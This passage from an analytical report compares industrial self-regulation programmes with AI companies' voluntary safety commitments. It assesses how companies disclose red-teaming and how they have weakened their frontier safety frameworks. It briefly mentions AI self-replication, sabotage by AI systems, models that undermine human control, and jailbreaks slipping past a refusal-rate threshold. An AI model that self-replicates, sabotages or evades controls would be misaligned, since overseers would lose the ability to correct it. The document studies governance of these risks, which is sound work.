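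Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry responded to the research by pointing out that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security programme with third-party verification. Responsible Care introduced third-party monitoring in 2005, and a 2013 study by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado found that members then began to pollute less than non-members. Daniel Berliner and Aseem Prakash (2014), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, cite this as evidence that outside monitoring curbs shirking. This is about as close as the literature gets to a test of outside monitoring, since the industry and the programme stayed the same. But the monitoring was introduced alongside other reforms, so it may not explain all of the improvement.

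### ISO 14001 and the certificate on the wall

ISO 14001 is an environmental standard that the International Organization for Standardization launched in 1996. Like Responsible Care, it covers management practices and sets no limit on pollution. A plant must review its environmental practices, adopt a plan, assign responsibilities and have a way to correct problems. Companies may declare that they meet the standard, but the organization strongly encourages them to have an outside auditor certify that they do, and certified plants undergo a new audit every year. Setting up the system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per plant.

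In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005) studied 3,709 American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, 151 of which were certified under ISO 14001, a voluntary environmental management standard, by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 that regulators listed each plant as out of compliance with air-pollution rules. To adjust the comparison between certified and uncertified plants, they estimated each plant's chance of joining from its size, emissions, inspections, past compliance and surroundings. They estimated that certification reduced the time a plant spent out of compliance by about 25 days a year.

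Most of that effect comes from the correction for which plants chose to join. Potoski and Prakash report that certified plants were out of compliance 11.4% of the time on average and uncertified ones 12.5%, a gap of about four days a year. (These figures look slightly off, because the paper also gives 11.4% as the average for all plants, 96% of which had no certificate.) A larger corrected effect is plausible, because the plants most likely to join had middling records and frequent inspections, and would probably have done worse than average without the programme. The result also held up under several other statistical methods. But the 25-day estimate depends on a model of who joins, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

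In *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, Prakash and Potoski conclude that certified plants also pollute less on average. Aravind and Christmann (2011), however, found no significant difference in environmental performance between certified and uncertified plants overall. When they looked at how well each certified plant had put the standard into practice, they found that plants that implemented it well did better than uncertified ones, while those that implemented it poorly did no better. Ferron Vilchez (2016) describes poor implementation as investing little time or money in keeping the system up to date. A survey of American certificate holders, *Why do standardized ISO 14001 environmental management systems lead to heterogeneous environmental outcomes?*, also found that implementation varied greatly and that this affected results.

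The two sets of findings can both be right. Potoski and Prakash measured whether plants obeyed the law, and a management system that reminds staff of filing dates and permit conditions could improve that without making the air much cleaner. The average effect of certification also depends on how many plants take it seriously. Either way, some plants passed an outside audit and kept their certificates while doing little with the system, which can happen because an auditor who checks that a plant has a procedure may not find out whether anyone uses it.

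### The UN Global Compact

The Global Compact, which the United Nations launched in 2000, asks companies to support principles on human rights, labour, the environment and, since 2004, corruption. To join, a company sends a letter of commitment from its chief executive. It must then report on its progress every year, but nobody verifies the reports. Under the original rules, a company could go four years without filing one before the Compact removed it. The founders deliberately made the system lenient because they hoped that companies would learn from each other, and they kept the entry requirements low so that companies with serious problems could take part.

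Berliner and Prakash tested that hope on 2,950 American companies between 2000 and 2010. Only 42 of them were members. To measure the outcome, they used ratings by outside analysts that divide a company's record into "strengths" and "concerns". Strengths include recycling programmes and written human-rights policies, which count even if they achieve little. Concerns include hazardous waste, large emissions and labour controversies. Earlier research had found that environmental concerns, but not environmental strengths, correlated with actual pollution and violations.

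After joining, companies' strengths rose by about 1.5 standard deviations relative to non-members, and their concerns rose by about 0.7. When Berliner and Prakash matched each member with five non-members of similar size and profits, both increases shrank by about a third. They found larger effects when they used a method that predicts whether a company will join from how many others in its sector have joined. Members' concerns did not fall in any of their models.

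Berliner and Prakash conclude that members took cheap, visible steps and avoided expensive ones. It's less clear that membership made companies worse. Companies that joined already had more concerns than others, and some might have joined for protection because they saw trouble coming, so their records would have deteriorated anyway. Members might also attract more scrutiny from analysts. They tested for this, and the increase in concerns remained, though with weaker statistical support. The more modest conclusion that joining did not reduce serious problems is well supported for large American companies.

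On the same division, an AI company's published framework or safety committee would count as a strength.

### What went with real change

Outside checking is the best-supported explanation for why some programmes worked. Responsible Care's members showed an advantage over non-members only after outside checks were introduced. ISO 14001, which had audits, was associated with better compliance, while the Global Compact, which had no checks, had poor results. But these programmes also differed in many other ways. Potoski and Prakash acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of why ISO 14001 worked, and their argument for audits rests partly on interviews with three plant managers and nine regulators. Aravind and Christmann's results also show that audits do not guarantee good results.

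There is less evidence on expulsion and other penalties. Responsible Care threatened to expel members but never did, so the study by King and Lenox cannot show what effect credible penalties would have had. ISO 14001 seems to have had no formal penalty for members that ignored the standard, apart from the yearly audit, yet it was still associated with better compliance. Perhaps members complied because they risked losing a certificate that customers and regulators respect.

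King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees's study of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body, as an example of penalties that worked. Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute could pass its findings to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and did so twice; in one case the commission inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. The study covers a single case with no comparison group, but it shows how a regulator can back an industry's own inspections with penalties. It led King and Lenox to propose that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders".

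Responsible Care's members were subject to environmental regulation throughout, so a general background of law was not enough. How closely regulators watch may matter more. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) used data on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to study when facilities that had formally committed to police themselves went on to improve their compliance. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Those with poor compliance records, which had the most to improve, were less likely to follow through.

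Short and Toffel also found that facilities followed through more often when they had committed without an explicit threat of penalties. This can still be reconciled with the case for sanctions. A company that signs to escape a particular punishment has what it wanted once it signs, but steady inspection gives it a reason to keep working. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King puts more weight on coercion, and lists pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation among the features of effective programmes, along with impartial evaluation. On this evidence, a credible threat of regulation probably helps most when somebody also checks what companies do.

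The White House and Seoul commitments resemble early Responsible Care and the Global Compact in that they assign no one to check compliance and carry no penalties. The September 2026 accord is closer to ISO 14001 because it has an outside auditor. How well it works will depend largely on whether the auditor examines the tests or only the paperwork.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

These studies were possible because the federal register already tracked pollution. It began two years before Responsible Care and covered both members and non-members. King and Lenox note that in many industries a study like theirs "would be almost impossible". AI has no agreed unit of risk, and no register records how dangerous each company's models are. Even for chemicals, researchers had to decide how to compare the toxicity of different substances, and the available scales agreed only loosely,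 though King and Lenox got similar results with one of the other scales.

Rare disasters pose a further difficulty, which the chemical studies avoided. King and Lenox measured routine emissions because serious accidents were too rare to show much about a company's performance. But the accident at Bhopal did much to ruin the industry's reputation, and most of the dangers AI companies promise to test for, such as help with a biological weapon, are more like that accident than like a factory's yearly emissions.

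The small number of companies is another obstacle. Berliner and Prakash had only 42 members to study, but they could compare them with more than 2,900 other companies. Twenty companies have signed the Seoul commitments, leaving few developers of comparable models to serve as a control group. One unusual company could change the result. The signatories also differ greatly in size and what they sell, so matching them with similar non-signatories would be mostly guesswork.

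The small number of AI companies might help limit free-riding, which is usually worse in large groups because each member's contribution matters less and shirking goes unnoticed. A handful of companies can watch each other, and a scandal at one would probably hurt them all. The nuclear industry had few companies too, but regulation had reduced the competition between them. A nuclear plant that spent time on safety therefore did not lose customers to a faster rival, as an AI company might if it delayed a model for further tests.

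## Scoring companies on the White House commitments

There is no public register of AI safety tests, so anyone checking the White House commitments has to start from what the companies publish. Wang and colleagues did this for all sixteen signatories in the first comprehensive study of the commitments. They found public evidence for about half of what the companies had promised. Their scores imply a figure of about a third for the promises about testing.

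### How the scoring worked

The wording of the commitments is too loose to score directly, so Wang and colleagues split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the text. The promise on societal risks, for example, became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, takes steps to protect privacy, and takes steps to protect children. Scoring 16 companies on 30 indicators required 480 judgments.

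The researchers counted only what the companies had deliberately published by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports, system cards and policies. They excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis. They first collected each company's main documents by hand. Then, for every company and indicator, they asked the AI search service Perplexity what the company had done since the start of 2023 that might fit the indicator, and read the pages it returned. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, the model they judged its most prominent or capable. For OpenAI this was o1, and for Meta it was Llama 3.3.

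A company scored one point if its documents showed that it had met the indicator, and zero otherwise. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs, giving a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the remaining 117 by discussion. The researchers call this substantial agreement, but it is roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. About half of the final scores are ones, so two people scoring at random in that proportion would agree about half the time. The researchers attribute the disagreements mainly to the commitments' ambiguous wording and the uneven detail in companies' documents.

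The researchers published the reason for every score, so readers can dispute any of them. They do not describe giving the companies a chance to respond to their scores before publication.

### What the companies scored overall

A company's overall score is the share of the 30 indicators that it met. OpenAI met 25, and 25 divided by 30 gives 83.3%, the highest score. Apple met four, which gives 13.3%, the lowest. In the version of the study in the proceedings of the 2025 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, the results section gives an average of 53.3%, or 256 of the 480 points. (The abstract of that version has 54%, and another abstract of the study has 52%.)

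Points that companies received by default raise this average. Watermarking, the marking of AI-generated sound and images, was the highest-scoring commitment at 92.2%, but half the companies received all four of its points because their flagship models don't produce sound or images. Without watermarking, the overall average falls to about 47%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The abstract gives an average of 17%, with eleven companies at zero. But in the company-by-company scores, Palantir gets all three points by default because the researchers knew of no frontier model it develops. With those points included, the average is 22.9% and ten companies are at zero. No company earned all three points by showing evidence, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting insider threats. The lack of disclosure is poor evidence that the other companies had weak security, since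 a company may reasonably keep its defences private.

Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for those that signed in September. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its members averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other companies.

These are nearly the same comparison, because all six forum members signed in July. The only other July signatory, Inflection, scored 36.7%, which is below the September average. So signing early probably mattered less than being the kind of company that joins the forum. Members also got credit for two indicators on information sharing because they belonged to the forum, which accounts for up to 6.7 percentage points of the gap of about 34. Wang and colleagues suggest that the July group's business practices fitted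 the commitments better. As with the environmental programmes, this is a selection problem, because such companies might have scored well without signing anything.

### The scores on testing

Five of the 30 indicators directly concern testing, three from the red-teaming promise and two from the promise of public reporting. On these five, the companies together earned 27 of the 80 available points, or 34%.

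| Indicator | What earned the point | Companies that earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming | Tests by staff, described separately from outside tests, that cover misuse, societal risks and national security | 7: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI |
| External red-teaming | An organised exercise with independent experts, and a description of what they did | 8: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Scale AI, Stability AI |
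| Coverage of risks | Red-teaming in every risk area that the commitment lists | 2: Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Reporting of safety evaluations | Published evaluations of severe risks, such as weapons or child safety, and not only of bias and offensive language | 5: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI |
| Reporting of adversarial testing | Published results of the tests used to judge whether the model was fit to deploy | 5: Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI |

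Only Anthropic and OpenAI earned all five points. Adobe, Apple, Inflection, Palantir and Salesforce earned none.

Coverage was the hardest point to earn because a company had to cover every risk area. Google had described red-teaming for weapons and societal risks, but not for the effects of tool use and interaction with other systems. Meta had not covered those effects either, and Wang and colleagues found no evidence that it tested whether its models could copy themselves. Microsoft's published testing tool also left out self-replication.

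A news article provides better evidence on this last gap than the scores do. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that neither Microsoft nor Meta appeared to test for self-replication, which the commitment names. A Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company did not specifically do so, but said it tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be considered a precursor. Meta may still not have broken the promise, because the July text covers only models more powerful than the industry frontier.

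Several companies had published safety evaluation results, but not on the most severe dangers. Microsoft reported safety tests for its Phi-4 model and Nvidia for Nemotron-4, but neither reported any on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cohere reported tests only for bias and toxic language. Google and Meta described how they did adversarial testing but left out the results.

The external red-teaming scores are the least reliable of the five. The commitment is to red-team every major release within scope, but Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI earned the point only for taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public event in 2023. The flagship models of Cohere, Nvidia and Stability AI came out in 2024, so testers at that event could not have tried them.

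IBM, by contrast, had engaged an outside company to red-team Granite, its flagship model. IBM scored zero because it did not explain how that company did the testing. Salesforce reported two external exercises and 19 internal ones, and scored zero for both. Apple and Inflection also mentioned outside red-teamers without giving enough detail. Judging by the companies' own documents, IBM probably came closer to keeping this promise than Cohere did.

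The number of companies counted as using outside red-teamers depends heavily on the standard of proof. The count is eight, but it falls to four if companies need more than attendance at one public event to earn the point, and rises to at least twelve if a company's statement alone that outsiders took part is enough.

### Scoring disclosure and scoring conduct

Wang and colleagues say they scored public disclosure. A company can score zero because it did nothing, because it did the work but published nothing, or because it published too little to satisfy the scorers. For most of the commitments, a zero doesn't clearly show a broken promise, because the companies promised to act but not to publish proof.

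Public reporting is the exception because publishing is itself the promised conduct. A company that published no evaluation of severe risks did not do what the commitment describes. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on that indicator, the study's closest result to a finding of non-compliance. A zero may still not be a breach, because the commitment makes an exception for dangerous capabilities and has a narrow scope. For example, Phi-4 is a small model that was well behind the frontier when Microsoft released it, so the July text arguably required no report on it.

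The choice of flagship model may also affect a company's scores, because its documents on one model may be better or worse than those on its others. Google's scores are for Gemini 1.0, although Google had released newer Gemini models by the end of 2024.

A score of one does not establish that a company tested well, because the rubric relies on the company's own unverified description of its tests. A short exercise earns as much as a long one if the company describes it well enough. The researchers acknowledge that "companies themselves control their scores by deciding what information to publish". They consider this fair because it holds every company to the same kind of evidence, but it also means that outside evidence of bad testing cannot lower a score.

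Transformer cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, in one week. A whistleblower told the newspaper that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to launch. That account might be unfair to OpenAI, and it concerns a different model from o1, but it is evidence about how the company tested. Under the study's rules, it could not affect the top score.

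Scorers can also disagree about what a document means. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, citing its 2023 announcement of the scheme as evidence that it covered problems with its models. In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work, told Transformer that the scheme excluded such problems. He judged overall that most companies technically met most of the commitments but often did so weakly. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' average score of 53%, though it sounds more favorable. Stein-Perlman accepted minimal steps as compliance because the wording allowed them, whereas Wang and colleagues often asked for more detail than the wording requires.

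The researchers argue that it is fair to judge the companies on what they disclose, because the companies made these promises in public and have spoken in favour of transparency. They add that companies could probably publish more without harming their security, reputation or finances. For example, each indicator on protecting model weights was met by at least one company, which suggests that the others could have disclosed something similar.

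This is a good reply to a company that claims it can't publish anything. It justifies using the scores to measure accountability, meaning how far the public can check a promise, but not to measure testing. On the four questions at the end of the section on decoupling, the study gives partial evidence about whether companies adopted the policy and whether they carried it out. It gives almost no evidence about whether the tests could detect a danger or whether a bad result changed a decision. The indicator on adversarial testing comes closest to addressing these last two questions, because it concerns tests used to judge whether a model was fit to deploy, but a company could earn that point and release the model whatever the result.

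### What the researchers recommend

Among their three recommendations for future commitments, Wang and colleagues call for precise wording that states a goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. A promise to red-team a model, for instance, would specify how much red-teaming is enough. The White House text fits on three pages, and they suggest that governments could put such details in an appendix to keep the main document readable.

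They also want commitments to match what each company does. All sixteen signatories accepted essentially the same duties, although some do little model development and so have few model weights to protect. Separate White House commitments from 2024 on sexual images made or shared without consent gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different kinds of platform.

Finally, the researchers want the public to be able to verify compliance. Six months after signing, companies might publish a report listing what they did under each commitment and, ideally, what they would not have done otherwise. The researchers praise a web page where Anthropic had already matched its actions to its promises, though they do not endorse the page's claims. They reject some of other companies' claims. Meta, for example, counted its public releases of information about its models as information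 sharing, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing something that was not already public.

The third recommendation would best distinguish substantive from symbolic compliance, provided that someone outside the company does the verification. A company could raise its score on a rubric like this one by publishing a report about itself, without changing its tests. If a commitment specified 100 hours of red-teaming, companies would probably deliver 100 hours, but some would stop caring whether the testers found anything. Precise wording would still be better than the present text, under which the researchers and the companies can't agree on what counts as compliance.

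Scoring can be useful even without access to a company's internal information. The paper cites Kogen (2024), who interviewed people at companies and civil society groups about an older index that scored technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights. Kogen found that the index gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information. A low score also gives journalists a specific question to ask a company, and the answer may be more informative than the score. Meta's reply to Transformer about self-replication was more informative than its score of zero on coverage, although Meta replied before Wang and colleagues had scored any company.

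### Whether disclosure has grown since

The White House scores stop at the end of 2024, so the study doesn't show any later changes. The most similar measure that has been repeated is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, on which Wang and colleagues modelled their method. Stanford researchers launched the index in October 2023 to score developers on 100 indicators of openness about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the first edition gave ten developers an average of 37 out of 100. The average rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

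Much of that fall may come from changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says that the 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators and that it made points harder to earn. That edition also added four companies that scored badly: DeepSeek at 32, Alibaba at 26, and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each. Stanford University (2025) counts 13 companies in total. Without the four newcomers, the average would have been about 48, so they account for nearly half of the 18-point drop. Stricter indicators could explain some or all of the rest.

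Some individual drops are harder to attribute to the stricter rules alone. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. IBM scored 95 under the same stricter rules, ten points more than any company the year before. Disclosure therefore probably fell at some large developers between 2024 and 2025, but the change in the average overstates the decline across the industry.

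The index is also only a rough guide to safety testing, because many of its indicators concern other matters, such as training data and computing power. IBM had the highest transparency score of 2025, yet Wang and colleagues gave it zero on all three red-teaming indicators. The two studies cover different dates and models, but a company can be open about how it built a model while disclosing little about attempts to make it misbehave. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds that developers rarely report frontier models' results on benchmarks for responsible AI, which includes safety, fairness and privacy.

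Stanford HAI concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company prioritises it, not on industry-wide incentives. Meta's record fits that conclusion, since its score halved after it had signed at both the White House and Seoul. Mistral, which had signed at Seoul, also became less open. Whatever their effect on testing, the commitments did not prevent either decline.

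## What the published safety frameworks say and how they have changed

The White House scores cover what companies published about tests they had run. The Seoul signatories also promised safety frameworks, which a company writes before it has any test results. Readers can check the company's later conduct against its framework and compare successive versions to see which duties it has dropped.

### Which signatories have a framework

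Three of the sixteen original signatories had frameworks before they signed. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga et al., 2024) reports only four published frameworks as of September 2024. The fourth came from Magic, a start-up that builds coding models and signed the Seoul commitments later.

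In December 2025, METR counted twelve published safety frameworks, including those from Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI. xAI had only a draft at the February 2025 deadline, so at most eleven of the twenty signatories had a finished framework on time.

The total then stopped growing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names six companies that promised a framework but had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) still put the total at twelve in March 2026, thirteen months after the deadline. By then, it was hard to argue that the six missing frameworks were still in progress. Most of the six companies attract less attention than OpenAI or Google, and the theory of decoupling predicts that companies that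 attract less attention will simply not do what they promised.

The remaining two companies, IBM and Samsung, appear on neither METR's list nor the one by Stelling and colleagues. The Seoul text calls for a framework that covers severe risks and sets thresholds for them. A company can have general rules on responsible AI, covering matters such as fairness and privacy, without having such a framework.

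The count of twelve may be generous, because METR finds capability thresholds in only nine of the frameworks; those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia have none. The Seoul commitments don't require thresholds to be based on capabilities, so this doesn't prove a breach. But Cohere's framework is mostly about ordinary product safety, such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination. Cohere leaves out nuclear weapons and self-replication, saying that research on those dangers is immature.

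xAI's late framework also shows why the date matters. Its February 2025 draft contained specific capability thresholds. In July, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds in tests of cyberattack skills, and in August it published a final framework without them. Stelling and colleagues, who report this sequence, add that Grok 4 came out with no model card, although xAI had committed itself to sharing evaluation results. The draft had also promised external red-teaming of xAI's safeguards. Under the final version, xAI "may" show vetted outsiders unredacted copies of its publications, and a promise to notify law enforcement immediately became "we may notify".

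The thresholds xAI removed were only in a draft, so removing them did not break a final commitment. However, xAI had promised a framework by February, released a major model without one in force, and then finalized a version that the model did not violate.

### How the twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, scored each framework on 65 criteria. The criteria come from a 2025 proposal by Siméon Campos and others for adapting the risk management of aviation, nuclear power and banking to AI. Campos is also an author of the study, so SaferAI was measuring companies against a standard it had helped write.

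The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight:

- **Risk identification** covers how a company finds dangers, including ones that nobody has listed yet.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation** covers how much risk the company accepts, and which measurements would show that a model exceeds it.
- **Risk treatment** covers security, safeguards against misuse, and monitoring.
- **Risk governance** covers who decides, who can object and who checks.

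For each criterion, a framework could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. It got 0% if it left the subject out, 25% for a partial treatment with few details, and 100% for an exemplary one. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". Two researchers divided the first round of scoring between them, and two others reviewed all 780 scores. A company's overall score is the average of its four group scores. Anthropic's group scores, for example, are 26, 21, 41 and 49, which average 34.

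| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
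| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

These scores predate Anthropic's rewrite of its framework in February 2026.

The frameworks were strongest on how a company decides whether to go ahead with a model. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for this, and six scored 75%. On single points, Anthropic earned 100% for stating how often it would test, in months and in growth of training computation, and OpenAI earned 90% for explaining how it would draw out a model's full abilities.

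The frameworks were weakest on risk analysis and evaluation, where they should define what "too dangerous" means. No company stated how likely a given harm could be before it became unacceptable. OpenAI came fairly close by defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but gave no acceptable probability. Nine companies scored zero on looking for dangers outside the known categories, and the other three scored 10%. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6%. All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

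Low scores are unsurprising because the researchers chose a standard from industries with decades of practice. A fairer comparison is with what AI companies have already managed. A company that matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. The gap is widest in governance, where such a company would score 75% against a median of 20%. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so most AI companies could have adopted more of these practices than they did. In risk analysis, the combined best answers would score only 39%, which suggests that some of the necessary methods do not exist yet.

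The ranking itself deserves less weight. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Because the researchers assessed only the frameworks, Meta came out just ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas assessments that include system cards and safety research put Google DeepMind well ahead. Companies outside the top five did best on 16 of the 65 criteria. They may have better practices that others could learn from, or they may find it easy to promise safeguards for models they are unlikely to build soon.

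### Why the same headings can hold so little

METR's comparison of the same twelve frameworks gives a more favourable impression. METR looked for nine elements and found three in every framework: safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability, and a procedure for updates. Eleven frameworks cover the security of model weights. Nine contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, G42, Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have all nine elements.

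Those six also have the highest scores in the SaferAI study, with Microsoft and Amazon tied. The two comparisons therefore largely agree on which frameworks are better. They differ on how good those frameworks are, because METR recorded whether a framework covers a subject, while SaferAI scored how much it commits the company to do.

METR includes xAI among the eleven companies whose frameworks address security, but Stelling and colleagues gave xAI's security measures a score of zero because the company wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". A reader can't tell what xAI does, or whether it has stopped doing it. The conditions for halting development are also vague. The highest score for a commitment to halt was only 50%, which four companies received. One of them, xAI, says it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are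 "material and unjustifiable".

A table of headings is therefore good evidence that companies know what a framework should contain, but it only weakly suggests that they have committed to anything. Lauren Edelman found a similar pattern in American employers' equal-opportunity offices. SaferAI's scores are more detailed but don't measure quality, so a company could earn full marks for defining a threshold even if it set the threshold so high that a dangerous model would pass.

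### One biological threshold in three versions

The most important wording in these frameworks sets the threshold at which a test result requires the company to act. METR's excerpts show that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all written such a threshold for biological weapons.

| Company | What crosses the line | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Meaningful" help that enables a novice with basic technical training to create a known biological or chemical threat | The tools available in 2021 |
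| Google DeepMind | Help for people with low to medium resources, in "reference scenarios", that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| xAI | Answers to at least 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry | Nothing; the line is a fixed rate |

Suppose a company finds that its new model enables a biology graduate to make a known pathogen that the graduate couldn't have made in 2021. With refusal training, the model answers 3% of forbidden questions. Under OpenAI's framework, the model has reached the "High" level, and the company may not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Under Google DeepMind's, whether the model has reached the threshold depends on the reference scenarios and how much harm counts as "severe", neither of which the threshold specifies. Under xAI's, the model meets the condition for release because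 3% is below the 5% limit.

xAI's line is the easiest of the three to check. It may even be an exception to the finding by Stelling and colleagues that no company sets a measurable standard for its safeguards. But it measures how often the model refuses, while the other two concern what the model enables people to do. A low answer rate gives little protection if an attacker finds a jailbreak that xAI's questions did not include. This is how means–ends decoupling could enter a framework: the company might meet its number every time without learning how dangerous the model is.

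OpenAI and Amazon also measure the same danger against different baselines. OpenAI's baseline is fixed at 2021, however good AI becomes. Amazon's threshold counts only the help a model gives beyond other publicly available research or tools. If rivals' models become part of what is publicly available, a model that meets Amazon's threshold one year could fall below it the next without being any safer.

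### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally used "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), each a set of safeguards the company had to have in place before it trained or released models above a certain capability. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed that design. The table compares the new text, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), with the duties in the previous version.

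| Duty | Before | Version 3.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment of potentially catastrophic models unless safeguards keep risk acceptable | Delay required only in two situations that depend on competitors | Weakened |
| Arguing that automated AI research is safe | Required once a model can do the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Recommended to the whole industry, at a higher threshold | Weakened |
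| Security against theft by states | Required at a later level | Recommended to the whole industry | Weakened |
| Testing | Full assessment after a fourfold growth in effective training computation, or six months of improvements | Evaluation results for every covered model in each Risk Report | Reorganised |
| Safeguards against chemical and biological misuse | ASL-3 protections | The same or stronger | Kept |
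| Outside review of whether Anthropic followed its procedures | About once a year | About once a year | Kept |
| Reporting overall risk | No regular report | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering some internal models too | Added |
| Safety goals | No public list | A public "Frontier Safety Roadmap", which is not binding | Added |

Anthropic must delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically speed up research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety. Anthropic must then hold back until its own safety case matches theirs.

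Neither covers the case that worries Anthropic most, a close race against a rival with poor safeguards. In that case, the company may go ahead even if it judges the overall risk to be high, but it must explain in a Risk Report why the benefits justify the risk and how its models compare with competitors'. If its argument rests heavily on what competitors are doing, it also needs approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. Under the old text, a bad enough result was supposed to stop the model, but now it leads to a published justification and, in some cases, these additional approvals.

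Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, point out that a footnote to Anthropic's old promise let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent ones. In the 2023 version, this exception applied only in an "extreme emergency"; the second version widened it. In their reading, the real change is that Anthropic now starts with weaker safeguards and promises stronger ones if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead, whereas it used to start with strong safeguards that it might relax if rivals did not match them.

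Anthropic has also changed which risks its policy covers. It added sabotage by AI systems and removed radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as references to cyberattacks, without explaining the removals. In 2024, it had already changed its self-replication threshold so that reaching it only prompts further tests. OpenAI's framework likewise lists self-replication and radiological weapons as research subjects, without thresholds. Yet the 2023 White House commitments include both as subjects for red-teaming. The companies may still test for them, but these frameworks no longer specify what result would oblige them to act.

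### Looser wording at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta

Google DeepMind revised its framework in 2025, and Stelling and colleagues compared the two versions.

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that speeds up AI research | Progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast | Progress substantially faster than "historical rates" |
| Cyberattacks | Two thresholds with quantitative benchmarks | One general definition |
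| The written case that a model is safe | "Will be updated" through red-teaming | "May be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Who reviews it | Three named councils | The "appropriate governance function" |
| Competitors | No provision for comparing risk with theirs | A small increase in risk relative to theirs can help justify deployment |

Each change makes it harder for an outsider to show that the company broke its rules. Version 3.0 covers manipulation and models that might undermine human control, which most other frameworks leave out, but Google DeepMind calls its levels for those dangers exploratory or illustrative.

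The idea of making safeguards depend on rivals also predates version 3.0. Google's February 2025 framework already described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that Google's own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Google had therefore taken part of the step that drew more attention when Anthropic took it a year later.

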